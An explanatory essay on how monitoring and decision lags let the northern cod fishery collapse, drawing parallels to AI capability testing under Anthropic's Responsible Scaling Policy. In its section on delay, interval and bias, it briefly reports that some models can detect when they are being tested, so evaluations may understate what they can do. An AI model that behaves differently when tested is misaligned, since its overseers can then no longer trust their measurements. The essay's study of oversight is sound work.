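# Monitoring lag and the speed of change in fisheries collapse and AI progress

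## How a monitoring loop works and what makes it too slow

A monitoring loop is the cycle of measuring something that changes, estimating its state, deciding what to do and doing it. Fisheries agencies run such loops to keep fleets from catching more fish than a population can replace. Developers and regulators of artificial intelligence (AI) run them to find out what new systems can do and put safeguards in place before those abilities cause harm. In both fields, each cycle takes time, and the fish population or the technology keeps changing in the meantime.

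Scientists recommended catch limits for stocks of orange roughy, a slow-growing deep-sea fish, off south-eastern Australia (a stock is a population that managers treat as one unit). The limits took at least five years to come into force, after a long debate over how much fishing the species could withstand. Brown, Fulton and colleagues (2012) report in *How long can fisheries management delay action* that several of the stocks had already collapsed by then. How late can action come and still be effective, and how does the answer change when the thing being monitored changes faster than a fish stock?

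### The loop in a fishery

NOAA, the US ocean agency, collects data on how many fish there are, how they grow, breed and die of natural causes, and how many the fleet removes (NOAA, 2025). Abundance data come mostly from scientific surveys, in which research ships or chartered fishing boats sample the sea according to a statistical design. Where no survey exists, scientists can instead use the fleet's catch per unit of effort, meaning the fish caught per hour or day of fishing, though NOAA cautions that they must allow for its biases.

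The data go into a stock assessment. NOAA Fisheries' *Stock Assessment Model Descriptions* uses the term for the whole process of gathering and analysing data, reporting on a stock's condition and estimating its sustainable yield. The core of the assessment is a model that estimates how many fish the stock holds and how fast they die and reproduce. Managers use these estimates to set a total allowable catch, the yearly limit on the weight of fish that boats may take.

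*Effects of Assessment Frequency and Data-Management Lag on Fishery Management Performance*, Sylvia's 2015 master's thesis at the University of Maryland, describes the steps from data to regulation, each of which takes time. Staff first enter and check the data and work out the ages of sampled fish. Updating an existing model then takes weeks to months, and building a new one takes longer. Peer review can add two or three months, and public comment and drafting regulations can add a year or more. In most US regions, getting from data to regulation can take up to three years.

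That time, the total lag, is the sum of two delays. The monitoring lag runs from a real change in the stock until those in charge have a reliable estimate of it. The decision lag runs from a reliable warning until a measure takes effect.

More scientists and faster computers shorten only the monitoring lag, and the decision lag can be longer. In the United States, up to two years can pass between the official finding that a stock is overfished and the first steps to address it, according to Ocean Conservancy's *Fisheries at a Crossroads* (2021). Shertzer and Prager argue in *Delay in fishery management* (2007) that managers hesitate because stricter limits are unpopular and cause immediate losses. Managers instead dwell on the uncertainty of the advice or hope that a good crop of young fish will make action unnecessary. The cases that Brown and colleagues gathered fit this explanation. Slow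 assessments and review schedules caused delays of up to about five years, but the longest delay, 15 to 25 years, occurred on the Dutch lake IJsselmeer, where the authorities put off cuts in fishing to spare fishers a short-term loss of profit.

### The loop in AI

The closest thing to a survey in AI is the capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do, including dangerous things such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, built its first Responsible Scaling Policy around such tests in September 2023. It committed to testing its models at set intervals during and after training, and to pausing if a model reached a defined level of ability before the matching security and safety measures were ready. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) uses the term "capability threshold" for a level, fixed in advance, at which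 existing safeguards no longer suffice. Fisheries managers use reference points, which are stock sizes fixed in advance, in much the same way, though this parallel is an inference that Anthropic does not draw.

Besides testing, people can learn what a model does from incident reports. After release, users, companies or outside researchers may notice and report that a system has caused harm or behaved in a way nobody intended. Such a report can start a correction, but its monitoring lag includes all the time the dangerous ability existed before anyone encountered its effects. Regulators and legislators can then turn test results and incidents into rules, which adds a decision lag. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI combines several of these steps. According to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, developers of the models with the greatest risks run lighter tests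 at trigger points during development, complete a full risk assessment before release and keep monitoring the model afterwards.

### Delay, interval and bias

People often call monitoring "too slow" when they mean one of three faults: the estimate is old by the time it arrives (delay), the measurements are too far apart (interval), or the index is wrong, however recent it is (bias).

Delays in the data and long intervals between assessments both leave managers with old information, and the average age of the data measures their combined effect. If data are *D* years old when a catch limit takes effect, and the limit stands for *I* years until the next assessment replaces it, the data are *D* + *I* years old at the end of that period and *D* + *I*/2 years old on average. The average is three and a half years for both a yearly assessment with a three-year lag and one every five years with a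 one-year lag.

Sylvia simulated 50 years of management under such combinations, with assessments one to ten years apart and lags of one to three years. One simulated stock resembled the fast-growing summer flounder and the other the slow-growing spiny dogfish. With good data, the two regimes just described gave about the same average catch. This match did not hold with poor data, when the yearly assessment with a three-year lag did only as well as one every seven years with a one-year lag. For the faster-growing stock, each extra year of lag reduced the average catch by about 2 percent with good data and 4 percent with poor data. Each extra year between assessments reduced it by about 1 percent with good data and 3 percent with poor data.

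Agencies have found ways to shorten both the lag and the interval. The council that manages the North Pacific fisheries has cut the lag to one year for most of them by collecting catch reports during the season, setting provisional limits two years ahead so that public comment takes place early, and, for some species, using only part of the latest age data. Many stocks go several years without a full assessment, and managers often keep the old limit in the meantime. *The interim management procedure approach for assessed stocks* (2020) proposes a cheaper remedy than a full assessment every year, which is to adjust the limit in those years using only the latest survey index.

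None of this reduces bias. Fleets fish where fish gather, so the catch rate can stay high while the stock shrinks, an effect known as hyperstability. This contributed to the collapse of northern cod off Newfoundland. Brown and colleagues included hyperstability in some of their simulations. At the strongest setting they tried, their equations imply that a stock at 10 percent of its unfished size would appear from catch rates to be at 20 percent. A rule meant to close the fishery at 20 percent would then not close it until the stock had fallen to 10 percent. Collecting the same catch rates monthly instead of yearly would not correct the error.

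AI tests have biases too. A model trained to refuse harmful requests may also refuse them in a test, and so appear to lack an ability it has; Anthropic warned of such false negatives in 2023. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues more broadly that tests lose their connection with behaviour in actual use, because developers compete on the results and train their models to score well, and because some models can detect that they are being tested. It recommends using evaluators with differing incentives, checking regularly whether a test still measures what it should, and setting an expiry date for every evaluation framework. All of these bring in evidence from outside the index, which is needed to correct its bias.

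Testing too often can make the tests worse. In October 2024 Anthropic lengthened the period after which improvements to a trained model require a full new assessment, from three months to six. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the three-month interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones and over developing better methods. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepted six months for now but argued that a test that old would not be reassuring enough once models came closer to being dangerous and progress sped up. Both points can be true, in which case a developer has to fund testing that is both faster and better.

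Sylvia's results allow a rough comparison between data quality and assessment frequency. For the faster-growing stock, yearly assessments on poor data brought in about 4 percent less catch than ten-yearly assessments on good data, with the same one-year lag, so assessing ten times as often did not fully make up for the catch lost to poor data. The yearly assessments did leave more fish in the water, and overfishing was rarer. "Poor data" in this model meant both noisier samples and drifts in the survey that the assessment did not account for, so the comparison mixes chance error with bias.

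### The arithmetic of a late measure

Suppose that a quantity doubles every *T* years and that the total lag is *L* years. When the measure takes effect, *L*/*T* doublings have passed since the change that prompted it, and the quantity has grown by a factor of

2^(*L*/*T*).

For a stock that halves every *T* years, the share left is 2^(−*L*/*T*). With a total lag of two years the results are these:

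| Doubling or halving time | Growing quantity, multiplied by | Shrinking stock, share left |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1.3 | 76% |
| 2 years | 2 | 50% |
| 1 year | 4 | 25% |
| 6 months | 16 | 6% |

The lag is two years in every row, but faster change turns it from a nuisance in the first row into a delay that makes the process useless in the last. Cutting the lag to one year reduces the factor of 16 to 4, which is a large gain, but the quantity is still four times its measured size.

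A safety margin follows directly. Let *C* be the limit that the quantity must not pass, and *x* its size when the warning goes off. By the time the measure takes effect the quantity has reached *x* · 2^(*L*/*T*), and this must not exceed *C*. The trigger must therefore sit at

*x* = *C* / 2^(*L*/*T*).

With a two-year lag and a doubling time of five years, action has to start at 76 percent of the limit. With a doubling time of six months, it has to start at about 6 percent, when there may be little sign of danger to show anyone who doubts the need to act.

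When a stock is shrinking towards a floor, the alarm has to go off above the floor, so the trigger is the floor multiplied by the factor instead of divided by it. Brown and colleagues set the floor in their model at 20 percent of the unfished stock. If the factor exceeds five, the trigger would have to be above 100 percent, larger than the stock was before fishing began. No warning system can then be early enough, and only a limit that applies from the start of fishing will protect the stock.

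Anthropic's 2023 policy contained a margin of this kind. The company measured growth in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model would have needed without improvements in training methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase and aimed to have its tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would reach the level of concern. In the worst case, a model passes the trigger just after one test and has grown fourfold by the next, so only a further 1.5-fold increase remains in which to run the tests and act on the results. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be.

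Instead of relying on an early trigger, fishery managers can take less all the time. In the simulations by Brown and colleagues, a lower ceiling on the catch was the most reliable protection against delay, and moving the trigger points worked less well when measurements were noisy. To keep the risk of collapse at 5 percent over 50 years, managers had to give up less than 5 percent of the harvest if the delay was under five years. For longer delays, in stocks whose natural growth was declining, they had to give up about 15 percent.

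The formula is ordinary compound growth, used here as an illustration and not a published law of fisheries science or AI governance. It assumes a steady rate, which real quantities need not follow. For example, if an invented stock of 100 tonnes grows by 10 percent a year while boats remove a fixed 20 tonnes, it falls to 54 tonnes after four years, 23 after six, and 5 after seven. The fixed catch takes a larger share of the shrinking stock each year, so a halving time estimated early on would make the danger look more distant than it was. Growth can also level off, in which case the formula overestimates it.

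Another difficulty with AI is that doubling a test score does not mean doubling the danger. Anthropic's 2023 policy set one of its thresholds at 50 percent success on a set of tasks related to autonomous self-replication. A model that goes from 25 to 50 percent has doubled its score, and a model at 60 percent cannot double it again, but neither fact shows how much more harm the model could do. Danger may hardly change over a long stretch of the scale and then rise steeply once a model can complete the one step it used to fail.

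### Governance by trial and correction

Most monitoring loops support governance by trial and correction, which means permitting something, watching the results and adjusting the rules. Fisheries managers work this way when they change a catch limit after a new assessment. In version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic called its approach to risk "iterative" in this sense. It reasoned that nobody can foresee which safeguards will suit models far beyond the current ones, so a developer should measure regularly and adjust. The argument is persuasive, because rules written far in advance can be wrong in ways that become clear only with experience.

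Adaptive governance needs a signal that is both timely and accurate. The lag formula applies to the timing. Issues in Science and Technology criticizes adaptive governance for assuming that the instruments guiding each adjustment remain reliable.

A monitoring loop also works only if failures can be corrected. A catch limit set slightly too high reduces the stock somewhat, and a lower limit next year can usually repair the damage, but a collapsed stock may not recover. Brown and colleagues counted a stock as lost at 5 percent of its unfished size because earlier research had found that stocks which decline by 95 percent recover little even after 15 years of reduced fishing. The EU's code likewise has developers consider whether a risk could materialise faster than anyone can mitigate it, and whether the damage would be difficult or impossible to reverse. Some critics of AI development claim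 that the first failure of a sufficiently powerful AI could leave no chance to correct it, in which case a faster loop would help only until that failure.

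## How the northern cod assessments missed the decline

Northern cod live off southern Labrador and eastern Newfoundland, in statistical areas 2J, 3K and 3L, from north to south. Europeans began fishing them around 1500. In the century before 1950 the catch averaged about 250,000 tonnes a year, and Harris (1990), in *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, found no obvious sign in the record that the cod were becoming scarcer. Then trawlers arrived that could fish deep water in winter, when cod gather there in dense schools to spawn. The catch peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968, of which foreign fleets took about 690,000, according to Baird, Bishop and Murphy in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*. By 1978 the total catch had fallen to about 140,000 tonnes.

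An international commission set quotas from 1973, but they did not limit fishing. *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL* (Bishop and Gavaris, 1982) lists a 1973 quota of 666,000 tonnes and a catch of 355,000. Fishing mortality, a rate written *F*, came close to 1.0 between 1973 and 1976. If only fishing killed the fish, the share surviving a year would be e^(−*F*), or 37 percent at a rate of 1.0 and 82 percent at 0.2.

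On 1 January 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles from its coast and sharply reduced the foreign share. Fishing mortality fell, and the cod began to recover. Managers aimed for a fishing mortality rate of 0.16 until the spawning biomass, the total weight of mature fish, reached 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. In 1983 assessors believed it had reached that range. The Canadian fisheries department's *Stock Assessment of Northern (2J3KL) Cod in 2006* puts the stock of cod aged three or more at about 3 million tonnes in the early 1960s, half a million in the late 1970s and just over a million in the mid-1980s. If those figures are right, the whole stock, including immature fish, weighed less in the mid-1980s than managers had thought the mature fish alone did.

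In 1982 a federal task force under Michael Kirby projected that the Canadian quota would reach 400,000 tonnes by 1987 (Emery 1992, *The Northern Cod Crisis*). It never rose above 266,000. Assessors were far less certain than the forecast implied. In June 1982 they had been unable to recommend any quota for 1983 because their data supported conflicting estimates of how hard the boats were fishing. Bishop and Gavaris returned to the question in September with more survey and fishery data (1982, *Further Considerations in Assessment of the Cod Stock in Div. 2J+3KL*).

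Catch rates were rising quickly, and critics called the assessments too pessimistic, according to the Fisheries Resource Conservation Council's *Learning from History* (1996). Fleet owners acted on this optimism, replacing old wooden trawlers with steel and fibreglass ones full of electronics for navigating and finding fish, and taking on large loans that only good catches could repay. The new equipment also changed what catch rates indicated about the stock, since a boat that finds cod faster lands more per hour from the same stock.

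### How assessors counted the cod

Assessors began with the catch, sorted by age. Harris, a university president who chaired a government review panel, explains the method with the cod born in 1982, which boats began to catch at age three, in 1985. Assessors add up the number caught at each age until none are left, then add an estimate of those that died of natural causes. The total is the number that entered the stock. Scientists call this cohort analysis or virtual population analysis. It is accurate about the past if the catch records and the estimate of natural deaths are right, but the total for the 1982 fish would not be complete until about 1995.

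Managers needed to know how many cod were currently alive. To estimate this from the catch, assessors had to assume a fishing mortality for the latest year, and that assumption largely determined the result. In Harris's example, the same catch of 150,000 tonnes implies a stock of 600,000 tonnes if boats caught 25 percent of the fish, and a million tonnes if they caught 15 percent.

Assessors used two indices of abundance to choose between such answers. The first came from autumn surveys, in which research ships towed a net at randomly selected stations in each depth zone and scientists scaled up the catch from the area the net swept to the whole zone. For the second, assessors calculated the catch per hour of trawling from trawler logbooks and adjusted it for differences between vessels, seasons and areas. Nets miss fish and boats do not go everywhere, so neither index is a true count, but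 each can still work if it rises and falls in proportion to the stock.

Assessors then matched the index to the cohort analysis, a step called tuning or calibration. Until 1988 they ran the cohort analysis with several assumed values of fishing mortality for the last year, each of which produced a different history of the stock, and looked for the history that best fitted the index. They wanted a high correlation, small discrepancies in recent years and a fitted line that passed close to zero. Baird and colleagues acknowledge that in virtually every case these criteria favoured different values of fishing mortality, so the assessors had to use their judgement and did not always apply the same criteria from one year to the next.

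The survey also always indicated a smaller stock than the trawler index did, and Baird and colleagues recall that assessors usually settled on a size halfway between. Murphy and Shelton (1997), in *Commercial Catch Rate Data as an Index of Cod Abundance*, reviewed the yearly reports and found averaging only in 1984, 1986, 1987 and 1989. In 1983 assessors had used the trawler index alone. Murphy is an author of both accounts. If one index is biased, averaging keeps roughly half of the bias, though it is a natural response when nobody knows which index is wrong.

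The trawler index in those years had a more specific flaw, which was that it combined catch rates from two different fleets. The logbooks came mostly from foreign vessels before 1977 and mostly from Canadian ones afterwards, and in September 1982 assessors joined the two series by scaling them to match in 1979. Murphy and Shelton later plotted catch rates against the reconstructed stock and found that the relationship differed so much between the fleets that no single line fitted both. The assessors' estimate of the number of cod fell in 1984, when they started using the survey again, and fell by a larger amount in 1985, when they dropped the older logbook data.

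### The inshore warnings

Most of Newfoundland's fishing communities depended on the cod that came inshore each summer to feed, which they caught from small boats with traps, gillnets and lines. By Emery's figures, the inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986, while the offshore catch rose from 117,000 to 179,000. Inshore fishers began to question the official estimates as early as 1985, according to *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, a master's report at Memorial University of Newfoundland.

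In 1986 their association commissioned three of the university's biologists to review the assessments. The resulting Keats Report concluded that since 1977 boats had taken 30 to 50 percent of the fishable cod each year instead of the intended 20. The fisheries department dismissed it as "superficial". In the same year George Winters, a scientist in the department, argued in an internal paper that the assessments had overestimated the stock since the late 1970s because the trawler index was biased. When he recalculated the index, weighting each area by the survey's estimate of the cod there, it fell between 1983 and 1985 instead of rising.

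According to the master's report, the department filed the Winters paper away. But Murphy and Shelton write that the scientific advisory committee discussed the paper in November 1986, and that the next assessment adopted a modified form of the weighting, which did not reproduce the decline. A ministerial task group led by the fisheries scientist D. L. Alverson followed in 1987. It also found that the department had been interpreting doubtful data too optimistically, but according to Emery, the stock turned out in 1989 to be well below the task group's estimate too.

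The fishers' inshore catch was a poor guide to the direction of the whole stock. In the 1997 reconstruction, the stock grew 1.6-fold between 1980 and 1985, while the inshore catch was falling. Murphy and Shelton think the inshore seasons were poor because few of the cod born in 1976 and 1977 had survived to reach the size that inshore gear catches. When the more numerous cod born from 1980 to 1982 reached that size, the inshore catch recovered, and it reached 113,000 tonnes again in 1990.

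The warning about the rate of fishing has proved much more accurate. Harris concluded that fishing mortality since 1977 had been at least double the intended level. *Northern Cod*, an article Rice wrote before the fishery closed, put fishing mortality at 0.4 to 0.5 by 1985. That rate removes 33 to 39 percent of the fish in a year if nothing else kills them, which is within the range the Keats Report had given.

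Assessors could not easily turn the fishers' experience into an index. Boats under 35 feet, which did most of the inshore fishing, kept no logbooks. Fish plants recorded their purchases from these boats on slips that gave the weight of the fish but almost never the time spent fishing. In the assessments of 1986 to 1988, assessors tried treating each slip as a day's work. The 1988 version suggested that catches per slip had been declining in 2J since 1983 and in 3K since 1982, with no trend in 3L. Assessors then stopped using this method, presumably because plants had started to spread one landing over several slips. At the Harris panel's hearings in 1989, fishers repeatedly asked for inshore data to be included in the assessments. The panel agreed that the department should build an inshore catch-rate index. It also thought the department might have taken the fishers' doubts more seriously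 if it had been less committed to believing that its strategy was working.

### The 1986 survey and the revision of 1989

The autumn survey of 1986 found far more cod than the surveys of 1984 and 1985. The assessors knew that no cod stock could grow so fast, but they had reasons to suspect that the earlier surveys were too low, which would make the increase less strange. The bottom water in those two years was the coldest since the surveys began, which could have kept cod away from the net. Those surveys also found fewer flatfish of species that boats hardly fished. For once, the survey was close to the trawler index, which made both seem more credible.

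The 1987 assessment put the biomass of cod aged four or more at about 1.5 million tonnes and fishing mortality at 0.21, almost exactly the target. By 1990 assessors had cut their biomass estimate for 1986 to about 60 percent of the earlier figure.

Assessors found the mistake in stages. In autumn 1988 they introduced a new calibration method, ADAPT, which compares the cohort analysis with the survey for each age separately instead of for all ages combined. Another year of data also did not support the high 1986 reading. A further assessment in January 1989, with all the data for 1988, confirmed the result. To fish at the intended rate, boats could take 125,000 tonnes that year, less than half the existing quota of 266,000, but the minister chose a figure much higher than 125,000. Harris blamed the 1986 reading on a change in the timing of the survey, and named three other reasons for the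 new advice: the better method, a real decline in the number of young cod, and increasingly efficient trawlers.

Harris tested the last of these by estimating fishing mortality in 1988 from the trawler index alone, leaving out more of the early years each time. With all the data from 1978 onwards, the estimate was 0.34. With data from 1981 it was 0.43, from 1984 it was 0.55, and from 1986 it was 0.45, close to the value the department had adopted. The early years made the stock look healthier because Canadian crews were still learning and re-equipping, and their improvement looked like growth in the number of fish. For a given catch, the estimated stock is roughly inversely proportional to fishing mortality, so using 0.34 instead of 0.45 makes the stock look about a third larger, a serious error but only half the size of the one in the 1987 assessment.

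Rice called the public's belief in a collapse in the late 1980s "erroneous". On this view, the assessors had lowered their estimates for the whole period since the mid-1970s, so the stock had grown less than they thought but had not crashed. Harris likewise saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival, but the panel noticed that the number of fish had fallen since 1984 even though their total weight had held steady. The cod were older and heavier on average, with few young fish to replace them. Fish aged five or younger had dropped from 39 percent of the catch in 1984 to 25 percent in 1988.

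Rice expected further growth because surveys had found many cod born in 1986 and 1987. Those fish disappeared from the surveys at ages five and six, between 1991 and 1993, and biologists still dispute how much of the loss fishing caused. In 1992 Emery reported a spawning biomass of between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, down from about 400,000 four years earlier. The assessors had corrected an old overestimate in 1989 but then missed the collapse that followed.

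### Why trawler catches stayed high

While the stock shrank in the late 1980s, trawlers kept catching cod at a good rate. George Rose and David Kulka, in *Hyperaggregation of fish and fisheries* (1999), traced this pattern, known as hyperstability, to the Bonavista corridor, a deep passage across the continental shelf off north-eastern Newfoundland. Catch rates rose in the corridor while they fell farther north. Murphy and Shelton report that between 1989 and 1992 trawlers kept their catch rates high by fishing dense schools in a small part of the fishing grounds, which contributed to overestimates of the stock up to 1990.

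An equation with an exponent chosen purely for illustration shows how much a catch rate can hide:

catch rate = *k* × density^0.5.

If the exponent were 1, the catch rate would be proportional to density. With an exponent of 0.5, it changes much less. If density falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the catch rate falls only to half (0.25^0.5 = 0.5), whatever the value of *k*. Anyone who assumed the two were proportional would conclude that half the fish were left, when only a quarter were.

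Density here means the density of fish where the boats are working, not the size of the whole stock. Such an equation cannot by itself explain why catch rates rose in the corridor, since with any positive exponent the catch rate falls when density falls. For catch rates to rise, the cod in the corridor had to be packing more closely together, or the crews had to be getting better at catching them. Both can happen while the total stock declines. If half of a stock dies and the other half crowds into a quarter of its former range, the fish there are twice as dense as before, and a trawler that works only in that quarter will have a higher catch rate.

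There are two possible explanations for the crowd of cod in the corridor. Boats may have fished out the northern groups one after another, which would make the stock appear to move south although no fish had moved. Or the cod may have moved. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, examined research from 1983 to 1994 and concluded that the southward shift of the early 1990s was real. Either way, the trawlers were sampling the part of the range where cod remained, and their logbooks held little about the part that had emptied, because captains had no reason to tow nets there.

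### The dispute over the cause

In the best-known explanation, the assessment error came from the trawler index. Jeffrey Hutchings and Ransom Myers argued in 1994 that reliance on this index was one of two main reasons why Canada had overfished the cod. They proposed that catch rates had varied with the 0.4 to 0.5 power of total stock size, so if the stock fell to a quarter of its earlier size, catch rates would still be half their earlier level or slightly more. Carl Walters and Jean-Jacques Maguire adopted this analysis in 1996 and stressed the danger of using commercial catch rates as an index of abundance at all.

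Murphy and Shelton rejected Hutchings and Myers's curve relating catch rates to stock size. Hutchings and Myers had compared raw catch rates from one size class of trawler with the total weight of the stock, whereas the assessors of the early 1990s had used adjusted rates for each age of fish. When Murphy and Shelton fitted both a curve and a straight line to the assessors' index, the two differed only slightly, and only for cod aged five and six. The straight line fit the data until about 1988, but in 1989 and 1990 catch rates were above the line, too high for the number of fish. Murphy and Shelton attributed this to either better fishing or cod crowding into a small area. They add that Walters and Maguire offered no new analysis.

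Both worked for the department whose assessments they were defending, and they took the suggestion that its scientists had skewed the results to suit policy as an attack on colleagues' integrity. Still, their technical objection is good, because a test of whether the assessors assumed the wrong relation has to use the relation they assumed. The objection also matters for the remedy, because an assessor who knows the shape of a stable curve can correct for it with a formula, but if the relation holds for ten years and then shifts, the old data contain no sign of the coming shift.

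Shelton returned to the question in 2005 with *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, which compares different possible relations between catch rate and stock size, then re-estimates the history of the stock from research surveys alone. Shelton found that the trawler index had contributed to overestimates in some years, but found no evidence that the assumed straight-line relation was a significant factor in the collapse. This doesn't rule out the decision to use trawler data as a factor. The reconstruction also drew on many later surveys, so it doesn't show what an assessor with only the surveys up to 1986 would have concluded. That assessor could have checked the misleading 1986 survey only against a trawler index that was itself too high.

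Dating the errors resolves much of the disagreement about them. In the early 1980s the trawler index was at fault. Murphy and Shelton agree, but they blame the combining of two fleets' records, while Harris and Baird and colleagues blame the growing efficiency of one fleet. In 1987 the largest single error came from the research survey, the source that critics of the trawler index wanted assessors to rely on. Between 1989 and 1991 both indices were misleading, because trawlers kept up their catches on the last dense schools and the survey found young fish that never reached maturity in the expected numbers. Walters and Maguire are right that commercial catch rates are dangerous, since the trawlers' rates stayed high while the stock was declining, but the claim that better use of those rates would have saved the cod has much less support.

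The assessments missed the decline mainly because their estimates were biased, not because their data were old. The 1987 assessment used a survey from the previous autumn, and the January 1989 assessment used data only months old, so faster processing would have helped little. But the bias lengthened the monitoring lag, because the lag continues until the estimates are right, however recent the data. Fishing mortality had been too high since the late 1970s, and the department recognised this only in the winter of 1988–89, about ten years later. Part of that delay was inherent in cohort analysis, which corrects its estimate of a generation of fish only as boats catch the rest of that generation.

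In the last years before the closure, delay would have been a serious problem even without bias. By Emery's figures, the spawning biomass fell by roughly three-quarters in the four years to 1992, or by half about every two years. If the decline was steady, an accurate measurement would have been about 40 percent too high after one year and about double the true figure after two.

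## Northern cod quotas from the first official warning to the 1992 closure

In January 1989 government scientists advised cutting that year's quota to 125,000 tonnes, to bring fishing mortality back to its target. Canada did not set a quota that low until February 1992, and it closed the fishery on 2 July 1992. The decision lag was three years measured to that quota, and about three and a half measured to the closure.

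### The quotas year by year

On 8 February 1989 the fisheries minister, Thomas Siddon, set a provisional quota of 235,000 tonnes. According to Emery, the aim was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Baird and colleagues, who assessed the stock, also expected a catch of that size to leave it about as large at the start of 1990 as it had been a year earlier. The minister was giving up growth in the stock to protect jobs, but on the estimates of the day this did not appear to threaten the stock's survival.

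Four days later the government appointed the Harris panel to review the science. In its final report, released on 30 March 1990, the panel called for an immediate cut in fishing mortality from at least 0.45 to 0.30 or lower, and to 0.20 as soon as feasible. The government accepted the report's basic principles but refused to lower the 1990 quota further because of the hardship this would cause that year. It pointed out that it had already cut the quota by 25 percent since 1988.

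| Year | Advice | Quota (tonnes) | Total catch (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 125,000 tonnes | 235,000 | 253,000 |
| 1990 | Harris: cut fishing mortality to 0.30 at once | 199,262 | 219,000 |
| 1991 | Harris: cut the quota again if fishing mortality is still 0.4 or more | 190,000 | 150,000 to 171,000 |
| 1992 | 50,000 tonnes (June) | 185,000, then 120,000 from 24 February | 14,400 by mid-May (Canadian boats only) |

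The higher catch figure for 1991 includes Canadian patrols' estimates of foreign catches, and the lower one relies on official reports. Both figures are below the quota. Ice kept many inshore crews from fishing that summer, and the inshore fleet took only about half its allowance. The quota had stopped limiting the catch, so the lower catch in 1991 was not evidence that management was working.

The February 1992 cut ended the winter trawler fishery and affected as many as 8,000 jobs, though inshore boats could continue without a catch limit. It brought the quota just below the 1989 advice, but the stock had shrunk since then. In June, scientists at a special meeting of the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization (NAFO), which regulates fishing outside Canada's zone, put the prudent catch for 1992 at 50,000 tonnes. After three years of cuts, the quota was 2.4 times the advised catch, up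 from 1.9 times in 1989.

The closure came four weeks after that meeting. The government could evidently act quickly, so administrative procedure does not explain the three years before.

### Why each step was slow

Jobs were the reason ministers gave most openly. In 1991 the fishery supported about 31,000 jobs directly and indirectly, nine-tenths of them in Newfoundland and Labrador. Taylor (2019), in *Will Northern Cod's Past Also Be Its Future?*, recalls running into leaders of the fishers' union at Ottawa airport in February 1989, when they had come to warn the minister about the effects of a large cut. Taylor, a former cod fisherman who later worked for the union, agrees that a couple of thousand plant workers and trawler crew would have lost their jobs, and that several communities would have lost their fish plants. The 1992 closure affected about 19,000 people, but nobody in 1989 knew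 that this was the alternative, since even the scientists who wanted the lower quota were not predicting a collapse.

The Harris panel proposed 0.30 as a staging point because going straight to 0.20 would have had drastic social and economic effects. It also warned that even a quota of 190,000 tonnes in 1990 might allow the spawning stock to keep shrinking, and that recovery would be harder and slower the longer the government waited. Money to soften the cuts arrived late. The government announced its first aid programmes for workers in December 1989, ten months after setting the quota, and a five-year programme worth $584 million in May 1990.

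Ministers also wanted more evidence, which was understandable when the same scientists had just cut their advice by more than half. The panel supplied some. It ran the data through several other methods, partly on computers at a British government laboratory in Lowestoft, and obtained estimates of fishing mortality between 0.35 and 0.62. It then projected what would happen if boats took 200,000 tonnes a year, almost exactly the 1990 quota:

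- If fishing mortality had been 0.35 in 1988, it would fall to 0.18 by 1994.
- If it had been 0.45, it would drop to about 0.33 and hardly change after that.
- If it had been 0.55, it would dip at first and then climb to 0.67 by 1994, because the same catch would take a growing share of a shrinking stock.

The same quota could thus mean recovery, stagnation or an accelerating decline, and the data could not firmly distinguish between them. The stagnation case gives ministers some defence, because it brings fishing mortality close to the panel's interim target of 0.30. But the panel thought fishing mortality in 1988 was actually at least 0.45, which ruled out recovery. The remaining uncertainty was a reason to cut the quota further, because an unnecessary cut could be reversed the next year, while an accelerating decline would get worse with each year of waiting.

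The reviews took up much of the time. The panel delivered an interim report in May 1989, after three months, and its final report states that the interim options still stood. In the ten months between the two reports, the panel heard from fishers and improved the scientific recommendations, but its central advice did not change. A second group then spent the summer of 1990 consulting the industry on how to carry out the panel's recommendations, and reported in October. Its summary, Dunne (1990), *Report of the Implementation Task Force on Northern Cod*, states that the government had accepted all but two of the 29 recommendations. The call for an immediate cut in fishing mortality is not one of the two, so the government apparently agreed to reduce fishing, even though Emery lists the further cut in the 1990 quota among the things it would not do.

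Some scientists were also hopeful. Rice estimated that the stock's weight fell by only around 10 percent in 1989 and 1990, and forecast further growth if catches stayed near 200,000 tonnes. The quotas for 1990 and 1991 met that condition.

Foreign fishing made restraint harder to defend. On average only 3 to 5 percent of the stock was outside Canada's 200-mile zone, mostly on the Nose of the Grand Bank. Yet by Canadian estimates foreign boats caught about 49,000 tonnes there in 1991, more than a quarter of the total catch. NAFO had declared a moratorium on cod fishing in that area in 1986, but members could opt out by filing an objection. The European Community, whose boats took most of the foreign catch, argued that a ban made no sense while Canada fished the same stock inside its zone. Harris wanted Canada to take control of the whole stock unilaterally if diplomacy failed, but the government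 replied that international law did not allow it. In September 1992, two months after Canada closed its own fishery, the Community agreed for the first time not to fish northern cod the following year. The timing suggests that Canada's own quotas had weakened its case against foreign fishing, though Emery does not draw that conclusion.

### The dispute over what killed the cod

Whether the delay led to the loss of the stock depends on how the cod died. Hutchings and Myers (1994), in *What can be learned from the collapse of a renewable resource?*, argued from trawler and gillnet catch rates that the decline had been gradual and that fishing alone could have caused it. The main rival explanation at the time was that many cod had died suddenly of natural causes in the unusually cold winter of 1991.

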